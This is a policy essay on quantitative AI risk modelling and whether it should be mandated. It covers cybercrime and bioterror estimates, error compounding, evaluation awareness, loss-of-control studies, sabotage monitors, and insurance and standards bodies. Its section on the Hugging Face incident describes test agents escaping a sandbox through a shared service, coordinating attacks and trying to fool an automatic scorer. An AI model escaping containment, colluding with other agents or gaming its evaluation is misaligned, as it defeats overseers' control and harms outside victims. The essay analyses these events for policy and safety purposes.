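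The number of criminals is harder to estimate than the chance that a technical step succeeds. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure was 12 gangs, compared with a baseline of ten, but their 90% range ran from about 4 to 58. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so as the AI became more capable.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. It was lower in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. A regulator who read only the totals might have concluded that AI makes espionage less harmful, when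 part of the drop came from the narrower ranges.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they think the models are already useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most. None of the four main factors (number of gangs, attacks per gang, success rate and damage) dominated across the nine scenarios, so a test of hacking skill alone would miss much of AI's effect.

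The models also assume that attackers can get around the developer's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their defences. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers the estimates, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Worms, bioterrorism and blackouts

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, uses simpler models and studies more extreme events. Its *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026), covers programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It multiplies estimates of how many attackers could release such a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage would follow. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, the extra damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

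Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and people with a good forecasting record. When respondents assumed that capability was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median for expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A developer would still have to find out whether its model gives attackers that capability, and Halstead and Righetti argue that developers should test for it.

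GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) takes the same approach to biology and aims to convert test scores into risk estimates. Righetti uses past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of similar events to work out what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates with the relevant skills by 10 percentage points. A regulator could use this kind of conversion to set a capability threshold, provided someone can measure that increase.

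The risks of advanced AI are difficult to measure. Experts at a January 2026 event gave several reasons: biological data are uncertain, results vary between environments, and people learn much laboratory skill by doing and cannot easily write it down (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). These problems make it hard to establish even a baseline for measuring any help from AI.

Baselines are a problem in cybercrime too. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* considers thresholds such as a 10% increase in cybercrime because of AI. No one can apply such a threshold without knowing the present total, and a 10% increase could easily be smaller than the uncertainty in that total. For the worst scenarios, there may be no past event of remotely similar size. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to black out around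 100 million people for about a week to be catastrophic. That is 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of dangers in less numerical detail. Assessors first list an AI system's features, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace how each feature could lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would make them possible. They then assign each risk to a band of likelihood and a band of severity, each of which might span a factor of ten. They write down their assumptions and combine the results in a report card.

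Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because there are no failure records from which to calculate a precise probability, and because an AI model can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Like the verbal ratings the EU Code allows, wide bands can hide differences near a threshold. In the invented example, the estimate of 0.3 large losses a year and the threshold of 0.2 would both fall in a band from 0.1 to 1.

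### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose a scenario has five uncertain factors, and the estimate for each could be three times too high or three times too low. If all five errors point the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the sizes of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the factor for the result is

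$$3^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 12$$

Real errors usually lie somewhere in between. If any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the factor is $3^{\sqrt{5 + 20\rho}}$.

| Correlation between errors | Possible error in the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times |
| 0.25 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 70 times |
| 1 | 243 times |

Even the best case is bad for a rule with a single threshold. If the estimate of 0.3 losses a year could be wrong by a factor of 12, the true rate could be anywhere from one loss in 40 years to more than three a year. But the example overstates the possible error for steps that usually succeed. An 85% chance of success cannot turn out to be three times as high, so errors of this size mostly come from rare steps and from quantities such as the number of attackers.

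The ransomware model shows the same effect with real estimates. If all nine steps were at their low values, an attack would succeed 0.11% of the time, and if all were at their high values, 43%. With the other figures unchanged, yearly damage would be about $2 million in the first case and $680 million in the second. All nine estimates are very unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by chance, but a shared flaw in the data could skew several of them together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge one such flaw, that the little information attackers reveal is typically about attacks that worked.

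*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes independence between factors as a common assumption in risk models, and usually a poor one. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and several of its authors build such models, so its criticisms are hard to dismiss as hostile. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping that malware escape detection. Modellers could estimate the link between each pair of factors, but every estimate would be uncertain, and the number of pairs grows from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by estimating the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

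### Why quiet years prove little

If a catastrophe has a yearly probability of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true probability is below *p*, someone would have to observe enough quiet years to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Yearly probability that the developer wants to rule out | Years without the event |
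|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

The last row is the target in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Nuclear regulators can shorten the wait by pooling data from similar reactors. A fleet of 400 adds 400 reactor-years of data every year, and could support a limit of 1 in 10,000 after 75 years without an accident. Pooling helps much less in AI because copies of a model share the same flaws, so running a million copies for a year is closer to one trial than to a million. The developer will probably replace the model long before it has run for enough years.

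Modellers can still check the more frequent steps of a scenario. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation, and also suggest changing each input to see how much the result moves, because an error in an input that barely affects the result matters little. Neither check can show that the total is right.

### How good the inputs are

The best direct evidence about AI and laboratory skills comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences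 was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis, the researchers estimated that novices with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That range is only moderately helpful to a modeller, since it runs from AI being a hindrance to AI more than doubling the success rate. The trial does rule out a very large effect for these novices using mid-2025 models. Models already scored well on written biology tests by then, so converting those scores directly into a risk estimate would probably have overstated the danger. But the result may not hold for later models or for people with some training.

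Experts have a mixed record at forecasting AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an average probability of 8.6% that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, gave 2.3%. AI models reached that level in July 2025. One result cannot show that a 2.3% forecast was unreasonable, but it suggests that skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to AI. A risk model that depends on predicting what AI will be able to do next year has the same weakness.

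The experts in the SaferAI study also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wide ranges, as might be expected, but others gave narrow ones. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

Larger panels do not remove the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected probabilities from 272 experts, and says the averages summarise what experts believe, not how often such harm would happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that modellers may need expert judgement where there are no data, but says the limits of such judgement for frontier AI have not been explored enough.

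The data on real attacks may get worse. Jackson and colleagues point out that databases of software vulnerabilities do not normally record whether an attacker used AI. As more criminals adopt AI, researchers will also have fewer attacks without it to use as a baseline. They might then have to run experiments with recruited participants, as Hong and colleagues did.

### False precision and other objections

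Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from the record of similar events, from a well-tested theory or from personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that human extinction by AI has no such record (no "reference class") and no such theory, so forecasters have only judgement, which looks like a measurement when written as a percentage. Forecasters also cannot prove their skill at predicting very rare events, because too few such events happen.

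The argument is convincing for extinction but weaker for ransomware, which has victims, prices and a long record. Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates because they let experts see exactly where they disagree, which verbal ratings can hide. This is a good reason to write estimates down, but a much weaker reason to let a developer release a model because its estimate is just under the limit.

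Adding detail to a risk model can make false precision worse. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that complex models were worthwhile with so little data, since a long calculation can look accurate while depending on a few guesses. They preferred several simple models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but all rank the same countermeasure first, a regulator can have some confidence in that ranking.

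Jackson and colleagues compare this to weather and climate research, in which scientists average several models. But the averaging method they cite weights each model by how well it has predicted past outcomes. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day, while people who model AI catastrophes have none and would have to choose the weights by judgement.

Another objection is that models omit scenarios nobody has thought of. A model that covers only some routes to harm gives a lower bound on the total risk, provided its estimates for those routes are right. The workshop participants concluded that such models are better suited to comparisons than to assurances of safety. But a regulator would still have grounds to refuse approval if a developer's incomplete model showed a risk above the threshold, because adding the missing scenarios could only raise it. A result below the threshold would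 give the regulator weaker grounds to approve, since the missing scenarios could bring the risk above it.

The law can also leave it unclear which probability to estimate. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that an AI system may look safe when judged by the probability of harm from a single conversation, but dangerous when judged by the probability of any harm within a year. In a hypothetical case, a one-in-100-million chance of serious harm per conversation sounds negligible, but a billion conversations a year would lead to about ten cases. The paper also notes that an assessor can report the upper end of the uncertainty range to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. This is another reason for a threshold to state the required confidence level.

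Finally, AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The workshop participants listed this "evaluation awareness" among their concerns about test data. A model that scores low on a dangerous task might then still be able to do it, while a high score is more reliable evidence. Testers can make the test more realistic, and Jackson and colleagues welcome the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. The problem is less severe for misuse, because testers can try the same methods a determined criminal would use to get dangerous help from the model. It is much worse if the danger is that the model itself will act against its developer.

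### Loss of control

Advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe that modellers could learn from, and experts disagree on whether one is likely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats the finding of an international scientific report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe.

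AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of existential risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 researchers gave estimates with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. With answers this far apart, a regulator could not defend any average against a developer who preferred a different one.

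The same work also asked AI models, which agreed much more closely than people did, with an average of 10.2% and most answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. They usually named loss of control as the main cause. Their agreement is weak evidence, since AI models learn from much of the same text and may be repeating a common view. Modellers who use simulated experts to save money also risk understating the uncertainty, because the AI models' answers varied less than people's. AI models are also a questionable choice for assessing the risk that they might deceive their developers.

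Even rankings of AI risks may be unreliable. In an expert study for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), participants ranked five scenarios in which an AI system might talk people into decisions that weaken their control over it. Almost every scenario came first on one expert's list and last on another's. The advice to trust the order of risks more than their size does not help when experts disagree about the order.

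Some researchers measure behaviour instead. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI models on several conditions that could lead to loss of control and multiplies the scores. The researchers then placed the models in simulated long-running tasks and counted failures. The correlation between the scores and the failures was 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two have similar capabilities. A regulator could use such a score to decide which model to examine first. The score does not give the yearly probability of a disaster outside the simulation, and it may miss a model that behaves well because it has detected the simulation.

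Developers have mostly described this risk in words, not numbers. Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 called the risk very low but not completely negligible, and gave no probability. Given the evidence, this wording is probably more honest than a number would have been, but a regulator could not compare it with a numerical threshold.

The Singapore Consensus proposes the more modest task of estimating how often each of the most promising methods for keeping AI under control works. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to catch an AI agent that tries to sabotage its code. Testers can plant 1,000 acts of sabotage and count how many the monitor misses. If it misses none, the 3/*p* rule supports a miss rate below about 0.3% for sabotage of that kind. The testers would still not know how often a real model would attempt sabotage, or whether it would choose a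 kind they had not planted.

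## Should risk modelling be mandatory for AI developers?

There is a good case for requiring developers of the most advanced AI to model its risks, but a much weaker one for blocking a release because the estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit. People who argue about "a mandate" often fail to distinguish these, so it helps to separate three degrees of obligation.

A duty to model would require a developer to build scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe they are, using any reasonable method. In the invented example of AI-assisted break-ins, the developer would have to report its estimate of 0.3 large losses a year and the assumptions behind it.

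A duty to use a set method would also prescribe how developers model risk, for instance which attackers to consider and how to combine experts' estimates.

If developers had to keep their estimated risk below a set limit, release would depend on the result of the risk modelling. With a limit of 0.2, a developer whose estimate was higher could not release the model until its safeguards had brought the estimate below 0.2.

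The laws now in force require developers to assess risk, but not to model it. Signatories to the EU Code have voluntarily accepted something close to a duty to model.

### The argument for a mandate

Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, it could lose at most a tenth of that amount. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes such companies as partly "judgment-proof", and adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks.

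Developers also hold most of the information. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the dates the researchers could study and could redact anything not already public. The researchers received more than a thousand full transcripts and were content with the redactions, but they had this access only because OpenAI invited them.

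Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A common rule would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered. However, writing a risk model is a small burden compared with delaying a product for months, so competition is a better reason for a common rule on when to stop than for a duty to model. Companies do sometimes slow down despite competition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in the autumn of 2026 and that Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks.

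The last premise is that a company can withdraw any promise it makes voluntarily. Anthropic did so in February 2026.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards needed at each. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the pledge also covered deployment. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge.

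Anthropic (2026) does not mention the pledge in its announcement, but gives three reasons for restructuring the policy: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone.

Anthropic's main example of the first problem was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

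Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains how capabilities, routes to harm and safeguards fit together and assesses the overall level of risk. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but those circumstances did not yet apply to Anthropic's models at the time.

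The premise therefore holds, because Anthropic withdrew a central promise, the promise to stop, on its own authority after two and a half years. By late May it had issued three more versions of the policy. But it promised more risk analysis than before, so a legal duty to model risks would have changed little at the company in February 2026. A legal duty to stop would have changed a great deal, though a regulator would have faced the same ambiguous tests. Legislatures can also repeal laws, but they have to do it in public and for every company at once.

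### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills called ExploitGym at the time.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

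The agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They first reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the same service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

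Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In their reports, OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find the solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

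OpenAI had several warnings. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed. By 26 May others had succeeded, and around then an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them.

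### Would a required risk model have covered it?

A risk model written in early 2026 would probably not have described this exact sequence. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. One of the outside investigators titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model in limited internal use had failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured.

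But a risk model could have been useful without predicting the exact sequence of events. OpenAI had designed its network controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, so it had foreseen the general danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had also listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as areas where the company was still developing threat models. An analyst who started from "our agents attack an outside company" and worked backwards would have had good reason to examine the shared service, because it was one of the few things that isolated agents could reach. Many of the agents also used the same password-like credential for it.

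Estimating the likelihood would have been harder. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way out. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one would escape is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{20{,}000} \approx 18\%$$

and the chance that three or more would escape is only about 0.1%. In reality the agents shared what they found, and hundreds took part. A modeller who assumed independence would have dismissed the event that happened as nearly impossible.

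The incident might also have fallen outside a mandate's scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, covers models deployed externally and only "in some cases" those used internally. The EU Act appears to exclude a prototype that a company will never sell, and the damage described at Hugging Face is far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk. A risk model of OpenAI's public products would also have been little help. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

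The most useful requirement would have been to revise the risk model after a near miss. Once agents had reached the internet in May, there was evidence on which to base the estimated chance of an escape, and a revised estimate should have been much higher before the July tests. But the analysts would have had to hear about the near miss, and OpenAI says that in early July even the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that agents were using the service to pass messages. A duty to model risk would therefore have helped only if it covered internal tests and required staff to report near misses to the people who maintained the risk model.

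### OpenAI's turn towards safety cases

OpenAI began asking for binding rules that autumn. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation".

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. They include the idea that a developer should make a safety case for a frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still ties safety cases to deployment. Making the safety case earlier, at training, makes sense because one of the models that did the damage in July was never meant to be deployed.

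The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" that would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but was not sure it would be enough. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

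Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, and that the company's chief scientist accepts that the measure is hard to compare between companies. The proposal also does not specify how the requirement would be enforced.

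None of this amounts to support for mandatory risk modelling. A developer could argue that a training run is safe because testers failed to break out of the sandbox, without estimating how likely an escape is or how much harm would follow.

### Immature methods and paperwork

One objection is that a law would freeze methods that do not yet work well. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds is an example. Even Touzet and colleagues, who want developers to model their risks, write that the practice is "still in its infancy".

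The best reply is that people improve a method by using it, as nuclear engineers did after the flawed Reactor Safety Study. This is a good argument for requiring risk modelling, but not for writing a detailed method into law, because an agency would have to rewrite the rules about as often as developers replace their AI models. It is an even weaker argument for a numerical limit, since the estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

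Another worry is that companies will produce safety documents without making their systems safer. The best-known account of how this happens is the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was already safe and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

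Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. An AI regulator could likewise ask for a short risk model that names the decisions it will affect and the results that would change those decisions. However, an inspector can easily check that a document exists but will struggle to find out whether engineers used it. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June despite a live alert, and a better document might not have changed their minds.

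### Incumbents, resilience and existing law

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that large technology companies were using fears about AI to win rules that would burden open-source competitors. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have made a similar case on behalf of start-ups. OpenAI has asked for mandatory regulation, which these critics probably see as support for their argument.

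A revenue cut-off, like the $500 million in the three state laws, protects start-ups but not the smaller rivals just above it. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. Stricter mandates would also cost more. A small team can write a basic risk model, but proving that a risk is below a set number could take large studies and many outside experts.

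Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of existential risk from AI too unreliable to guide policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose that governments instead make society more resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover from them. They also worry that efforts to limit who can build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies and leave society more fragile.

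A risk model can help with resilience by showing which defences would prevent the most damage. For example, Murray and colleagues' cybercrime models compare how much AI helps at each step of an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather better evidence about AI, which fits reasonably well with a duty to model. But this argument for modelling does not support a numerical risk limit, because blocking a release over an uncertain forecast is close to what they oppose. Their objection is weakest for harms from which society could not recover, though they would answer that the evidence for such harms is speculative.

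Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that courts, consumer-protection agencies and product-liability law can deal with many of AI's harms. These laws give developers a reason to be careful, but they mostly apply after the damage, when the developer may be unable to pay and a victim may not know which AI model was involved. This objection is convincing for a catastrophe but much less so for ordinary losses, such as when an AI agent damages another company's servers, because both companies have lawyers and the developer can afford to pay damages.

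The objections bear very differently on the three degrees:

| Objection | Duty to model | Duty to use a set method | Duty to stay below a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods are immature | Weak, if developers can change methods | Strong | Strongest |
| Paperwork replaces safety work | Strongest, because nothing depends on the result | Strong | Weaker, but developers gain from a low estimate |
| Costs favour incumbents | Weak with a revenue cut-off | Moderate | Strong |
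| Resilience matters more than prediction | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Existing law suffices | Moderate for ordinary harms, weak for catastrophes | Same | Same |

Lawmakers who start by requiring only that developers model risk therefore avoid most of the objections, but they are the most likely to collect useless documents. They could make this less likely by requiring developers to revise the model after near misses and to explain in writing what they changed as a result. Neither requirement depends on an agreed method or a risk limit.

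### Evidence-gathering laws

Singer and colleagues defend California's approach as a way to avoid choosing between early rules, which may be bad, and late rules, which may leave people exposed. SB 53 requires companies to provide evidence and gives public bodies some power to verify it, so that lawmakers can write better rules later. Its main advantage over a voluntary framework is that companies cannot stop publishing a policy, though they can still rewrite it.

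The approach depends on companies producing useful evidence. A developer that never works out how harm could spread from a test environment to an outside victim has nothing to disclose about it. A duty to model would fill that gap without changing the rest of the law. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California should build on SB 53 with stronger ways to evaluate models and learn about serious incidents.

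### Liability with compulsory insurance

A government could also make developers pay for disasters and leave insurers to work out the risk. Trout models this on nuclear power. The developer's liability for what he calls a Critical AI Occurrence would have three features:

- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.
- It would be exclusive, so only the developer would pay, which reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money.
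- It would have a cap, because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

Developers would have to insure against this liability, so they would pay a premium now in place of an uncertain loss later. Even if a company thought its model harmless, an insurer with its own money at stake would set the premium.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped nuclear liability at the most insurance the industry could buy, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of compensation under the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together. Trout's $200 billion is more than 100 times that total,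 so governments would probably have to guarantee much of it.

Insurers would also need a definition of the event they cover, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes about what counts as an AI incident. Trout's definition includes events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, and OpenAI and its insurer could argue for years about whether the Hugging Face incident meets it.

### Would insurers build risk models?

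Trout expects insurers to model the risks of AI. They usually set prices from past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes, so they would have to work out how a disaster could happen. He cites nuclear insurance, where insurers use such models and also send specialist engineers to inspect plants. The cover would be so large that insurers would have to pool their money, which would remove their usual reluctance to pay for research that competitors can copy.

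The nuclear record is less encouraging about timing. American insurers were covering reactors from the late 1950s, but the first full study of reactor risk came out in 1975, and the government paid for it. Insurers evidently managed for years without one. They can limit how much they cover and, as Trout himself notes, they charge extra for uncertainty.

A cap also weakens an insurer's reason to study the worst cases. Suppose a $2 trillion catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but with a $200 billion cap the insurer expects to pay only $200 million. It would expect to pay the same for an equally likely $200 billion catastrophe, so it has little reason to find out which of the two it is insuring.

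Insurers would have the same trouble getting information as everyone else. They could refuse to cover a developer that would not open its records, which is a strong threat if the law requires insurance. But they might find it cheaper to charge a high premium and ask few questions. Trout does not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation, and the two would work better together. If the law already required each developer to write and update a risk model, an insurer could start by trying to prove that model wrong.

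## Who should set the method and the tolerable level of risk?

At present, developers mostly decide both how to model risk and how much risk to accept. Technical bodies are well placed to set the method, but the tolerable level of risk is a political choice.

Choosthe method and setting the tolerable level of risk are separate decisions, though people often merge them. In the invented example of AI-assisted break-ins, a cybersecurity expert can help to estimate whether attackers will succeed 20% or 30% of the time, but can't use that expertise to establish that one $1 billion loss every five years is tolerable and one every three years is not. That depends on what people gain from the model, who suffers the losses and how cautious people want to be.

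Senator Cantwell's policy framework could let one agency set both the method and the tolerable level of risk. According to MeriTalk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before release. If the standards included a limit on risk, NIST, which specialises in measurement, would be deciding how much risk the public must accept.

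### Candidates for setting the method

A common method would tell developers which attackers to consider, what to compare their estimates with, how to combine experts' judgements and how to report uncertainty. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) judges standard-setting processes by how quickly they respond, how much technical expertise they have and how legitimate they are, which includes resisting capture by industry. Legal force matters too, because developers can ignore mere advice. A rough comparison looks like this:

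| Body | Expertise on frontier AI | Speed | Independence from developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Moderate, but it receives developers' reports | Moderate | High | Strong, through the AI Act |
| NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | High in measurement and testing | Moderate | High, but priorities change with the administration | None unless a law refers to their work |
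| UK AI Security Institute | High, since it tests models itself | Fast | High, but it needs developers' cooperation | None |
| ISO/IEC | Broad, with less on frontier models | Slow | Mixed, as industry leads much of the work | None unless a law refers to the standard |
| CEN-CENELEC | Similar to ISO/IEC | Slow | Mixed | Potentially strong in the EU |
| Frontier Model Forum | High, since its members build the models | Fast | Low | None |

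The EU AI Office oversees the Code of Practice, which is the most detailed official procedure but lets developers express risk in either numbers or words. NIST published a general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a companion for generative AI in 2024. The 2023 framework recommends that companies define their risk tolerance, but Koessler and colleagues found little guidance in it on how to do so. They found the same gap in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a 2023 British government paper that recommends risk thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute has since issued more specific technical guidance.

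The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Its main standards, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, both date from 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) says they mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. The committee typically revises a standard every five years, and most of its standards are behind a paywall. Delegations from many countries have equal votes, which makes the process more legitimate but slower.

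CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. Their work has concentrated on high-risk uses such as recruitment, not on frontier models. If they write a standard on systemic risk and the EU adopts it, a developer that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, a presumption that following the Code does not provide.

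The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published guidance in 2025 on setting thresholds and measuring how much risk a model adds. Its members know the technology best, but they would have to pay for any demanding method they proposed.

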